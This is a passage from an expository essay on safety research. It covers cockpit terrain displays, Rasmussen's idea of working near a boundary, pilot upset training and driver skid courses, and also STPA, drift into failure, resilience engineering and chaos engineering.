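Pilots kept significantly more clearance when they could see the layer. In the easy situations with the layer, they came within 900 feet of the ground in only one of 32 runs at each of the two levels of aircraft performance that Comans tested. In the hard situations with good aircraft performance, some pilots without the layer cleared the terrain by 500 feet or less, while clearances with the layer clustered around 1,000 feet. Violations of the 1,000-foot margin also became less common in the hard situations, but the improvement was smaller than in the easy ones.

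Pilots without the layer passed less than 500 feet above the ground about ten times (excluding deliberate cases), apparently without knowing how low they were. This suggests that limit-seeking is only part of the problem. Some pilots flew low because they liked a shorter route or had accepted the risk, but others couldn't judge their height from the picture. The layer helped with this because pilots could measure their height against its thickness.

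Pilots kept looking for limits. In 29% of the easy runs, they saved fuel by changing to a combination of power and climb angle that kept them just above the amber layer. They were still working close to a boundary, but it was 1,000 feet higher than before. So a designer may be able to use people's habit of adapting to a visible limit by giving them a safer one.

This depends on pilots accepting the new limit. One pilot ignored the layer, and another aimed into it because he was comfortable with less clearance. Comans's pilots had little reason to distrust a 1,000-foot margin. But people who regularly cross a line without harm may come to see it as too cautious, as Cook and Rasmussen described in hospitals. Sixteen short runs are too few to show whether pilots would do the same.

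The display also didn't let pilots tell a slight violation of the margin from a dangerous one, because amber filled the whole upper part of the picture once an aircraft dropped below 1,000 feet above the terrain. Pilots most need to see that difference when recovering from a mistake. Comans suggested using several shades of amber for different heights.

### Terrain and traffic together

In his other experiment, Comans returned to the side-view display of Rijneveld and colleagues because he suspected that its design had led pilots towards the ground. The display showed the traffic conflict as a large solid shape and the required terrain clearance as a thin line, so the traffic looked more dangerous. He redrew both hazards in the same style, each with an inner area for the physical danger and an outer one for the safety margin.

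Eight experienced pilots and eight aerospace students took part. Half of each group used the old display and the rest used the new one. They flew four scenarios in which they had to climb over terrain while avoiding another aircraft. Comans expected those with the new display to keep further from the ground.

He found no clear gain. The students who used the new display had more terrain clearance in all four situations, but the experienced pilots did not. The choice of route could affect clearance far more than the display did. In one situation, those who climbed over the other aircraft cleared the ground by at least 5,000 feet, while those who passed beneath it could not clear the ground by much more than 2,500. With only four students and four experienced pilots using each display, one or two such choices could change the result.

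Nobody in either group entered the 1,000-foot margin above the terrain. Two people, both using the new display, entered the protected zone around the other aircraft. One did so deliberately to gain height, and the other thought the danger had passed and climbed too soon.

Flight paths did vary less among people who used the new display. Comans took this as a sign that these users were more aware of the constraints and could carry out their plans more precisely. If so, the display could help considerably, because someone who stays close to a limit depends on small, predictable movements. However, a different small group used each display, so the difference may have come from the people rather than the display.

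Comans gave three main reasons for the lack of a clear result:

- Participants had too little training. Comans had explained what the display showed but not how to use it, to avoid steering them towards a particular strategy. Most simply kept their arrow out of every coloured area, and the students treated the task rather like a game.
- The situations rarely gave anyone a reason to use the safety margins. People could solve all four by staying in the open space, so they had little use for a distinction between a rule and a physical danger.
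- There were too few participants.

These explanations are plausible, but Comans offered them after seeing the result and has not tested them. He proposed a better test, using situations in which the only way out crosses a safety margin. If trained pilots with the old display hesitated or chose the wrong margin to cross, and those with the new one did not, that would show that distinguishing the two kinds of limit helps pilots.

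Training is also a practical problem. One experienced participant pointed out that pilots could hardly be expected to remember their training on a feature they almost never used because it was meant for rare events. Several others wanted to know how soon a conflict would happen, because the display gave the same warning whether the danger was minutes or hours away.

### How close is close enough?

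Rasmussen suggested that people may be able to work safely close to a boundary if they know where it is. The terrain experiments support part of this. Pilots who could see what their aircraft could do avoided the mountains, even when flying close to them. But the simulators gave the pilots perfect information. If a terrain database puts a ridge 100 feet too low, a pilot who aims to clear it by 50 feet will hit it, though a 1,000-foot margin would be enough.

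In some of Comans's runs, the aircraft's steepest possible climb fell from 4.5° to 1° as it gained height, and several pilots failed to notice in time that they would not stay above the amber layer. Because they had aimed for the top of the layer, they could still continue in relative safety. If they had aimed to just clear the rock, they would have had much less room for the same mistake.

This supports working close to a visible rule-based limit and keeping the space beyond it for surprises and emergencies. It gives less support for working close to the physical boundary. Researchers could test the second idea by letting pilots choose their own clearance, cutting the power partway through the climb, and comparing how many recover with each display.

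## Practising near the boundary

A display can show a pilot where safe flight ends, but the pilot still has to know what to do there. Rasmussen therefore proposed practice as well as visible boundaries. He believed people find many limits by crossing them slightly and coming back.

Rasmussen argued in *The role of error in organizing behaviour* (1990) that errors play a part in both learning and keeping a skill. Someone learning to type gets faster until wrong letters start to appear, then slows down a little. Without the wrong letters, the typist couldn't tell how fast is too fast. The limit is lower with cold hands or on an unfamiliar keyboard, so even an expert makes occasional slips and adjusts to them.

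Rules of thumb develop in a similar way. A plant controller may find that the sound of a pump can replace a gauge reading, and learns how far to trust the sound from the times it misleads them. When people face an unfamiliar fault, they often try something to see what happens. Rasmussen therefore treats an error as a failed experiment, whose consequences depend heavily on whether the person can undo it.

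People cannot locate a safety limit from success alone. A driver who takes an icy bend at 30 km/h without sliding knows only that the limit is above 30. If the tyres begin to slip at 40, the driver also knows that the limit is below 40, at least on that ice. When a system hides or prevents every slip, its operators cannot learn where control starts to fail. For example, if an automatic valve always cools a reaction vessel in time, the operator does not learn how quickly the temperature can climb.

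That is a reason to let operators make the mistake somewhere harmless, but not to remove the valve, since a real explosion is too dangerous to learn from. Rasmussen and Batstone had left open how to do this in plants that keep people well away from danger. Simulators and practice areas are the usual answer, but their results can be very different, as aviation and driver training show.

### Noticing, staying inside and recovering

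Coping skills include three abilities, and practice at one may do little for the others.

| Skill | Driver on ice | Pilot close to a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the boundary approach | Feels the steering go light | Sees the speed falling and the nose high |
| Staying inside it | Slows down before the bend | Lowers the nose or adds power early |
| Recovering | Steers out of the slide | Pushes the nose down firmly, even near the ground |

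To practise coping skills safely, people need to be able to reverse their mistakes. A skid pan has nothing to hit, and an instructor can reset a simulator. Software engineers who cause failures on purpose make sure they can stop the test. Learners also need prompt feedback, because someone who hears about a mistake a month later can hardly connect it with what they felt at the time.

The recovery zone used for practice should also resemble the real one. Suppose a car slides sideways at two metres a second and the driver needs two seconds to regain grip, so the car moves four metres. On a wide skid pan the driver recovers safely, but on a road with one metre to spare the car ends up in a ditch or in front of a lorry. A driver who has practised only on the pan may not realise that they need four metres of space to recover.

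### Upset training for pilots

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to push the nose down to reduce the angle, which is hard to do when the aircraft is sinking towards the ground. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls instead. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a 2025 study, they also overrode the automatic stall-prevention system. The aircraft crashed in Clarence Center, New York.

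Accidents like this one, and the loss of Air France 447 a few months later, led regulators to require upset prevention and recovery training. An upset is an unintended departure from the attitudes and speeds of normal flight, such as a stall or a very steep bank. The training teaches pilots to recognise a developing upset, to act early enough to prevent it, and to regain control if one occurs. It therefore covers all three coping skills, at least in principle.

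Pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. But the crews in several recent fatal accidents had met something much more unusual, and they reacted late or did something that made it worse.

Part of the difficulty is physical. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise*, distinguish two reactions that people in aviation often confuse. Startle is a reflex that follows something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It can disrupt simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise occurs when what someone perceives doesn't match what they expected, and it lasts until they work out what is going on. A fault that develops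 silently can cause surprise without startle.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that a startled or surprised pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. So a pilot who has performed the right response many times may still not use it when it is needed.

### Familiar and unexpected emergencies

Casner and colleagues (2013) tested airline pilots on three events from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change in the wind, and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots faced each event both in the form they knew from training and in a form they did not expect. They handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

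This is probably because routine training doesn't include practice in noticing problems. A pilot who arrives at the simulator knowing that an engine will fail just after take-off practises the response, but not recognising the failure or choosing what to do about it.

Dutch researchers then tested whether less predictable practice would help. They divided 20 airline pilots into two equal groups, mostly at random, and had them fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Both groups practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs over about half an hour. One group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same exercise several times. The other group heard only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing.

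The pilots were working near a particular boundary. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot holds it straight with the rudder and ailerons, which depend on the air flowing over them and therefore weaken as the aircraft slows. In this aircraft, they could no longer balance a working engine at high power below about 80 knots. As a rough illustration, if their force grows with the square of the speed, the largest share of full power that the pilot can balance at a speed of *v* knots, up to 80, is

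(*v*/80)²

At 72 knots this is 81%, and at 64 knots it is 64%. A pilot who is slow and starting to roll may therefore have to reduce power, although the natural response to low speed is to add it.

The researchers next gave both groups a flight that neither group had practised. On take-off from an unfamiliar runway, the right engine lost more than half of its thrust. The left engine faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, so the pilots needed more speed or less power to keep control. They then had to land.

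Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. When the aircraft had slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, the good engine was at 56% of full throttle on average in the predictable group and 19% in the varied group. If the two kinds of practice were equally effective, a gap in landings this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 experiments.

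The pilots also faced an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower after take-off. Neither group had practised this, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how power, speed and control are related without making them better at handling surprises in general. A training programme would therefore need to cover the main principles of a process, because trainees won't learn them from unpredictability alone.

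Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice. The researchers acknowledged that this might have helped them later, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. These three are the most interesting participants for Rasmussen's argument because they had crossed the boundary without harm. A follow-up could test the effect by letting half the trainees lose control in the simulator, stopping the others just short, and giving everyone the same surprise afterwards.

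During practice, the varied group took longer to identify the failures, so an airline that judged training by how smoothly sessions went would have picked the worse programme. The test came soon after practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

### When the simulator is wrong

A pilot in a simulator learns the behaviour of a mathematical model that engineers fit to measurements from real flights. They have far fewer measurements beyond the stall than in normal flight, because testing there is dangerous, and small differences in airflow there can have large effects. A real aircraft may drop a wing sharply at the stall while the simulated one sinks with its wings level. The pilot then learns that recovery only requires pushing the controls forward, and first experiences the roll in an emergency.

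An error in the model can also put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the Dutch researchers' simulator had set the critical speed at 75 knots when the real aircraft needed 80. A pilot who had carefully explored the limit in the simulator and found 77 knots safe at full power would have learned to fly three knots below the real critical speed, and more practice would increase the pilot's confidence without making the pilot safer.

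Simulators are still useful here because much of the training covers what happens before the stall, where the model is good. Pilots can practise noticing the falling speed and lowering the nose early. For the rest of the training, the simulator could alert the instructor when a flight leaves the range that engineers have measured, so that the instructor can end the exercise or warn the pilot that a real aircraft may behave differently.

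### Skid courses for drivers

Skid-pan training for winter driving, an appealing illustration of Rasmussen's proposal, has had disappointing results in several countries that tried it with large numbers of drivers.

Norway offered courses in driving on slippery surfaces and in the dark, both in basic driver training and in a later second phase. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured their effect on accidents. The courses in basic training made no difference. In the second phase, the course in driving in the dark reduced accident risk for a couple of years, but the slippery-road course increased it. Both effects appeared only among men.

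Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to evaluate a Norwegian slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. Accident risk was higher after the course by all three methods, though only one of the increases was statistically significant. Christensen and Glad were unsure whether the course did harm but confident that it did not reduce accidents.

Finland made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1990. Finnish researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 drivers, half of whom had qualified just before the change and half just after, and about three-quarters replied. The researchers found no effect on accidents in slippery conditions for men or women. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training*, a systematic review of 82 publications by Beanland and Huemmer (2021), describes the Finnish result as no significant change, although International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines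 adverse effects of skid training* reports more crashes in Finland. The evidence that skid training causes harm therefore comes mainly from Norway.

Other driver courses have also failed to prevent crashes. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, cites a review of 24 randomised trials of further education for licensed drivers, which found no reduction in crashes.

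### What learners took from the skid pan

Overconfidence is the usual explanation. In a Swedish experiment, 53 learner drivers each trained for 30 minutes in a car fitted with equipment that simulated a slippery road. Instructors taught one group to brake and swerve as skilfully as possible in a critical situation. They used the same kind of manoeuvre to show learners in the other group that their own ability was limited and unpredictable. A week later, all the learners estimated their skill and then took a test.

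Half an hour of training in technique led people to rate themselves higher than half an hour of training on limits did, but the researchers found no difference in how well the two groups performed. The experiment had no untrained group, so both may have improved a little.

*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, explains that the movements that correct a skid are complex and sometimes counterintuitive, and a short course can't make them automatic. Learners still leave thinking they have mastered them.

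Students may remember a different lesson from the one their instructors intended. In four Nordic countries, skid instructors considered anticipating danger more important than manoeuvring the car, but their students finished the course thinking that the two mattered equally. This is understandable, since a learner who spends the day sliding a car around will probably remember that better than advice to slow down.

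Overconfidence may not fully explain accidents, however. Drivers who took Finland's new course were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads than earlier drivers, but they had no more accidents. *Are young drivers really that over-confident?* also disputes the popular view that beginners are reckless, because sounder studies find that experienced drivers with fewer accidents overstate their ability more than beginners do. Confidence probably matters when it changes where, when and how fast someone drives.

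A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the benefit of a course. The number of crashes is the number of skids multiplied by the chance that a skid ends in a crash. Suppose 1,000 untrained drivers have 100 skids a year and crash in 10% of them.

| After the course | Skids | Chance of a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Better recovery, same driving | 100 | 8% | 8 |
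| Better recovery, 25% more skids | 125 | 8% | 10 |
| Better recovery, 40% more skids | 140 | 8% | 11.2 |
| No better recovery, 10% more skids | 110 | 10% | 11 |

If a course cuts drivers' chance of crashing in a skid by a fifth, but they then skid a quarter more often, they crash as often as before. If it improves only their confidence, as the Swedish result suggests is possible, any extra risk they take makes them less safe.

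### Training people to keep away

Practice can instead show people how little they can do once they start to lose control. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) supports this approach, in which drivers learn their own limitations and how to avoid dangerous situations. On a skid pan, an instructor might ask a learner to stop before a line at 40 km/h and then at 50. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that stops in 40 metres from 40 km/h needs about 62 from 50. The learner overshoots by more than 20 metres, which no steering technique would have prevented.

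Glad's night-driving course may have worked this way. Driving at night can show people how late an unlit pedestrian comes into view, without teaching them a manoeuvre that seems to solve the problem. His results don't establish that this is why the course worked.

Even courses that show drivers their limits may leave them feeling better prepared than they are. According to SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?*, courses focused on preventing skids don't appear to harm road safety, but people who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery conditions.

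The Norwegian researchers Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) sorted 169 driving students into four types, from sensation seekers to safety seekers, and tested a skid course adapted to their attitudes. They found no significant effect on accidents or confidence, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect on accidents. For example, if one student in ten has an accident during the study, half the sample will have about eight accidents, and a drop to four could easily be due to chance.

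Hazard perception training, which teaches drivers to spot trouble early, has more encouraging results. After Denmark introduced structured training that emphasised hazard perception, manoeuvring crashes and crashes between vehicles fell significantly. Beanland and Huemmer found that most evaluations of such training reported improvements, such as earlier glances towards places where a hazard might appear. But nearly all of these studies were small and short, and few measured crashes. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, published in December 2025, describes a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that should provide more evidence on crashes. The trial will compare professional lessons on the road, online hazard training and an unrelated safety course, with 333 learners in each group, and follow their crashes for six months after they get their licences.

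### Why pilots and drivers differ

Drivers control much of their own risk. They decide whether to go out on an icy evening and how fast to take each bend, so a driver who gains confidence can start driving faster within minutes. Airline pilots have less freedom, because schedules, air traffic control and company rules determine most of where and how they fly. A pilot who feels confident about recovering from stalls has few opportunities to fly closer to one, so training can improve the pilot's chance of recovery without adding many upsets.

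Pilots have some choices, such as whether to continue an approach in bad weather, and some of Comans's pilots flew lower than they needed to. The Dutch training experiment measured surprise and performance but not whether the pilots would take more risks afterwards. Airlines could find out by comparing recorded flights from before and after upset training.

The effect of training also depends on who takes it. Airlines choose their pilots and test them repeatedly, while a driving course has to work for nearly everyone, including people who enjoy sliding. Beanland and Huemmer report earlier research in which training helped only "careful" drivers. Self-selection also makes training harder to judge. In New Zealand, drivers who took an approved course could get a full licence sooner. Trained drivers as a whole did no better than untrained ones, but those who declined the earlier licence had 45%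 lower odds of a crash than untrained drivers. The course may have helped those who waited, but they may well have been more careful to begin with.

Airline pilots also repeat their training, returning to the simulator throughout their careers, whereas most drivers visit a skid pan once. Beanland and Huemmer recommend spreading practice over time, and they describe a Dutch study in which learners on an intensive course had significantly more incidents after getting their licences. Refresher sessions also seem to help maintain the benefits of hazard perception training.

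Ordinary driving provides far more repetition than any course. Norway's transport research institute, TØI, surveyed young drivers and found that their accident risk halved during the first nine to ten months on the road. Some of this drop may come from growing older or choosing easier journeys, but it is also what Rasmussen would expect from people who make many small mistakes, such as braking a little late, and see the result at once. However, a beginner on a public road can't be sure that the next mistake will be small.

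Pilots also practise under supervision. An instructor can point out that a recovery succeeded only because the aircraft had plenty of height, and a second pilot may catch a later mistake. Drivers are on their own after skid training, and by the time they next skid, they may have forgotten the technique but still remember learning it.

But skid courses have faced a more demanding test than pilot training. Researchers judged the courses by crashes on real roads and the pilot training by performance in a simulator. Fatal accidents are so rare in flying that a direct test is hardly possible. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, so an airline with a million flights a year would expect one about every seven years. The airline could not tell from its own record whether upset training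 prevented half of all accidents involving a loss of control or none of them.

### What to practise

The evidence favours varied, unannounced practice that is spread over time and focuses more on noticing problems and acting early than on dramatic recoveries. For the reaction vessel from the earlier examples, an instructor could warm the cooling water by ten degrees during a simulated shift without telling the operator. An operator who waits for the usual shutdown signal will then act too late and lose control.

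The instructor should let that happen. The operator can then rerun the episode to find the last moment when a response would have worked, and which earlier reading could have warned them. The instructor should change the cause in later sessions, perhaps to a weak pump or a faster reaction, so that the operator learns how heating and cooling interact instead of memorising one fault.

People need to practise recovery too when they can enter the recovery zone involuntarily, as a pilot can in sudden turbulence. The case for this practice is weaker when they mostly choose how close to the boundary they work, and a brief lesson in recovery may then be worse than none. Trainers can check for this by recording the margin people keep in normal work before and after the course, as well as their performance in the simulator. If recoveries improve but the margin shrinks, the operators are using their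 new skill to work closer to the boundary.

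## What to do when the boundary is unknown or moves

An instructor can rehearse a runaway reaction because an engineer has calculated the temperature at which it starts. Many organisations have no such figure, and Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a French safety researcher with long experience of the chemical industry, doubts they can count on getting one. In *Revisitando os modelos de segurança*, a chapter of his book on thirty years of accidents, he praises Rasmussen's diagram for showing how organisations adapt. But the diagram's lines encourage readers to imagine identifiable limits, and he points out that nobody knows whether anyone can draw those limits in advance.

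People sometimes discover a boundary only by crossing it, as happened with BSE. Other people's decisions can also move a boundary, as they did for the crew of the Herald of Free Enterprise. The most awkward case is a boundary that people partly decide among themselves.

Suppose the chance that a night nurse notices a deteriorating patient too late is 1% when looking after four patients, 2% with six and 4% with eight. The risk climbs steadily, with no sudden jump at any number. A hospital that sets the safe limit at six has decided that 2% is acceptable, and the nurses or the patients' families might have chosen differently. Even a very accurate measurement of the risk at six patients would not give an analyst a reason to call six the boundary.

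Le Coze therefore wants to add constructivism to Rasmussen's programme, the view that people build their knowledge through experience and dealings with each other rather than simply observing the world as it is. In *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy (2)*, he traces Rasmussen's models to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Rasmussen drew society as a stack of levels, with laws passing down from government and reports coming back up. Le Coze objects that this makes government appear to have more control than it does, and leaves out the filters between levels. If a supervisor softens bad news before passing it on, managers will misjudge the safety margin even if every report arrives on time.

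Even so, harm is not a matter of opinion. *Is resilience engineering realist or constructivist?* (Le Coze and Pettersen, 2008) discusses the radical constructivism of Ernst von Glasersfeld, who judged a model by whether it serves its users' purposes rather than whether it matches reality, but still accepted that the world makes some actions impossible. A ferry with too little stability will capsize whatever its owners have agreed. The objection is therefore much stronger against a staffing limit than against the temperature limit of a reaction vessel. The objection also matters in practice because Le Coze concluded from his own research that a safety model has to make sense to the insiders who will act on it, so researchers should develop it with them.

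### Working back from the harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from the harm she wants to prevent and works back to the constraints that would prevent it. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains an accident as a loss of control over how a whole system behaves, rather than as a chain of failures, as older models do. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) argues that engineers should move from making components more reliable to enforcing constraints on behaviour, partly because software and automation have brought new causes of accidents.

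STPA, the model's method of analysis, has four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards that concern them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for unsafe commands, and finally they work out how each one could arise. Thomas (2020) sorts the unsafe commands by type. A controller may give a command that causes a hazard, or fail to give one that is needed. It may also give a command too early, too late or out of order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then rewrites each case as something the controller "shall" or "shall not" do.

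*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* uses a train door controller as an example. The hazards include doors closing on a person in the doorway and doors opening when the train is moving or not at a platform. The analyst decides whether each command would be hazardous in each situation where the controller could give it. The paper's table does this for the command to open the doors, including when there is a fire on board.

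| Situation | Opening the doors | Keeping them shut |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, no fire | Dangerous | Safe |
| Moving, fire on board | Dangerous | Dangerous until the train stops |
| At a platform, no fire | Safe | Inconvenient |
| At a platform, fire on board | Safe | Dangerous |
| Stopped between stations, no fire | Dangerous | Safe |
| Stopped between stations, fire on board | Risky, but may be the only way out | Dangerous |

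The first two rows give a constraint that the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving. They also show that the doors can't be analysed alone, because a burning train has to stop before anyone can leave it.

The controller could break this constraint without any component failing. Suppose it gets the train's speed from a sensor on the wheels. The driver brakes on an icy rail, the wheels lock at 5 metres a second, and the train slides, slowing by 0.5 metres a second every second. The sensor correctly registers that the wheels have stopped turning, and the controller opens the doors as its program requires, even though the train will take ten seconds to stop.

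If the designers make the controller wait until the reading has been zero for three seconds, the train is still moving at 3.5 metres a second when the doors open. Waiting eleven seconds would be enough on this rail but would delay every stop. A better solution is to add a second sensor that measures movement over the ground and keep the doors locked unless both readings are zero. Engineers can also record each time the sensors disagree to learn how often the old design would have opened the doors too soon.

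In *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), Leveson credits Rasmussen and describes how she applied his ideas to engineering specifications and accident models. She keeps his view of safety as a control problem involving several layers of an organisation and, like him, prefers setting limits to prescribing sequences of actions. But she relies less on operators to see the boundary and cope when they reach it. In the train example, the design holds the doors shut, and the driver doesn't need to know how close they came to opening. This is an advantage where nobody could safely practise coping at the limit, but it gives the driver no experience of that limit.

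Some constraints do apply to people. In Thomas (2016), for example, an operator must open a barrier once a vehicle has authorisation. Like the rule to stop heating at 10 bar, this constraint doesn't prescribe the rest of the job.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* addresses the worry about unknown boundaries. Engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but they can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing its hazards thoroughly. For example, a lock that holds the doors shut on a moving train protects passengers whether the command to open comes from a software error, a damaged cable or a confused member of staff.

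STPA can also reveal dangers that a search for broken parts would miss. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis on the automation planned for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, found that a train could depart with an undetected passenger between its doors and the platform doors while everything worked normally. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2026) examined the addition of a conductor to an automated high-speed train. The conductor provided a backup but also created new risks, because responsibility was split between two people with different information, the conductor and a control room operator.

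These results are useful, but the method works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. An analyst of cattle feed in 1980 would have had no reason to write a constraint against BSE. Where risk rises gradually, someone also has to set the limit. STPA can produce the rule that a hospital must not give a nurse more patients than the nurse can watch safely, but it can't determine how many patients that is.

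### Drift into failure

A constraint can also weaken after engineers put it in place. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this "drift into failure". The idea comes largely from Rasmussen's account of migration, but Dekker gives more attention to the organisations that are supposed to prevent drift.

Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000 after a jackscrew assembly in the tail failed and the pilots could no longer control the aircraft. The part failed because of poor maintenance, and Dekker wanted to know how the airline's maintenance had become so poor despite its many protections. He argued that the maintenance committees, working groups, regulators and manufacturer had all helped move the airline towards an accident, although their purpose was to prevent one.

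It is hard to make the boundary visible when the people who would set the limit on the display may be drifting too, and each small change looks like normal work by normal people. Dekker concluded that this drift can't be described in terms of broken parts and human errors. His case has the same weakness as other studies that start from an accident.

### Stretching at the edge

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004, studies how people and organisations cope with surprise. One of its founders, the American researcher David Woods, assumes that resources are finite and that change is continuing (*There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, 2020). If both assumptions hold, no organisation can prepare for everything, and its preparations will eventually go out of date.

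Woods separates robustness, the ability to handle problems that people anticipated, from the ability to handle problems they did not. He calls a central part of the second ability graceful extensibility and develops the idea in *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018). A system has it if it can change itself to deal with a new kind of trouble. Woods defines it as the opposite of brittleness, in which performance collapses suddenly. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes graceful extensibility when software fails in a way its designers never considered. The operators work out changes on the spot that get the system working again.

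Woods's boundary is different from Rasmussen's. *Transgressing the boundaries* explains that Woods thinks of an envelope, like the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly. It has several edges, and crossing any of them can cause an accident. In Rasmussen's diagram, only crossing the safety boundary can do so, because pressure keeps work away from the other two. Rasmussen also expected the pressure to save money to push working practice towards the boundary, while Woods expects it to make the system more brittle when it gets there.

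An emergency department can get into trouble in two ways. Its staff may gradually skip checks until an ordinary mistake harms a patient, a drift that Rasmussen called migration. Or they may work as they always have, but a motorway crash brings in more patients than they can treat. Showing staff how their practice has drifted would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

Suppose the department can treat ten patients an hour and 14 start to arrive. The queue grows by four an hour, and care becomes unsafe when it reaches 20. Staff on call need two hours to come in, and with them the department can treat 16 an hour. If the nurse in charge calls them at once, the queue peaks at eight and then shrinks. If the nurse waits until 16 people are queuing, which takes four hours, the queue reaches 24 by the time the same staff arrive.

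Woods calls this kind of failure decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to respond faster than it can add more. He also describes people working at cross purposes, like the hospital staff who held on to beds when their hospital "went solid", and people who persist with a strategy after conditions have changed.

The nurse could call for help only because somebody had kept a list, trained the staff and agreed to pay them. Woods (2019) emphasises that organisations must invest beforehand to be able to respond to surprise. But on-call staff cost money every week and most weeks nobody needs them, so Rasmussen's cost gradient pushes the hospital to cut this reserve too. A hospital would need to track how much reserve it has left as carefully as its distance from any other limit.

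Richard Cook, Rasmussen's co-author on hospitals, compared the ability to adapt to bone's ability to heal. A doctor can set a fracture with little understanding of how healing works, because the bone heals itself, but developing a drug that strengthens bone requires far more. Managers can likewise often protect their staff's existing ability to adapt before anyone knows how to increase it, for example by letting the nurse call for help without waiting for approval. Some in the field call this style of management guided adaptability. Managers help people adjust to events and monitor where the adjustments lead, instead of trying to hold everyone to a central plan.

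### Looking for the boundary on purpose

Software engineers can often cause a small failure, watch what happens and undo it, which hospitals and railways mostly cannot do. This practice is called chaos engineering. Hatch (2024), in *Defence at the Boundary of Acceptable Performance*, presents Rasmussen's diagram as its underlying theory and the experiments as a way to detect and reinforce the boundary.

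An invented exercise shows the steps. An online shop receives 500 page requests a second, and its server can work on 200 at a time. Each page normally takes 0.1 seconds, so about 50 are in progress at any moment. The server gets product recommendations for each page from a separate program, and the engineers want to know what will happen if that program slows down.

1. They choose a measure of normal service, which is that at least 99.9% of orders go through.
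2. They write down what they expect: slow recommendations will annoy customers but won't stop orders.
3. They decide when to stop. A switch will end the test automatically if orders fall below the target or the server has 160 pages in progress.
4. They delay the recommendations by two seconds for 1% of requests, and the pages in progress rise from 50 to 60.
5. They raise the share to 5% and then 10%. The pages in progress rise to 100 and 150, and orders still go through.
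6. They end the test, because the pattern is clear.

The number of pages in progress is the rate of requests multiplied by the average time each takes. If *p* is the share of slow requests, it is

500 × (0.1 + 2*p*)

which reaches the limit of 200 when *p* is 15%. The engineers have located the boundary without crossing it, and their expectation was wrong, since a fault in a minor feature could stop the whole shop. The calculation also shows how the boundary moves. On a busy day with 1,000 requests a second, the server would fill up when only 5% were slow.

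The engineers then change the server so that it gives up on recommendations after an extra 0.2 seconds and shows the page without them. At ordinary demand, the server now copes even if every request is slow. On the busy day, it still fills up when half the requests are slow. The engineers repeat the test because the effect of the repair is also a guess until they have tried it.

An error budget deals with the negotiated part of the boundary. The owners of a service declare in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If they aim for 99.9% availability over 30 days, they allow about 43 minutes of complete outage. While some of that allowance remains, engineers can release new features and run experiments. When it runs out, they stop releases and work on reliability. The limit is chosen, like a ratio of six patients per nurse, but everyone can see it and nobody can quietly loosen it after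 a good month.

The budget doesn't measure the distance to a collapse. The shop in the example could go a month without losing an order, even though one slow program could make it lose all of them. An organisation that treats an unspent budget as proof of safety is making the same mistake as a refinery that judges its safety by its record of cuts and bruises.

Tests also give no information about the boundary in the periods between them. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, proposes using the people who run a system as a continuous source of that information. He notes that an organisation that learns only from accidents gets no feedback between them, gradually forgets them, and may draw the wrong lesson from a poor investigation. If managers let regular reports from operators influence decisions, the reports could add a steady pressure away from the boundary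 to the existing pressures towards it. This seems well suited to a boundary that moves, since operators often notice a change in conditions before it appears in any statistic. It won't help much with faults that operators can't see.

### The quarrel over Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, concluded more broadly from this work that safety is a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions. He called this view Safety-II, and gave the name Safety-I to the familiar aim of having as few accidents as possible. Under Safety-II, researchers should study work that goes right as well as work that goes wrong.

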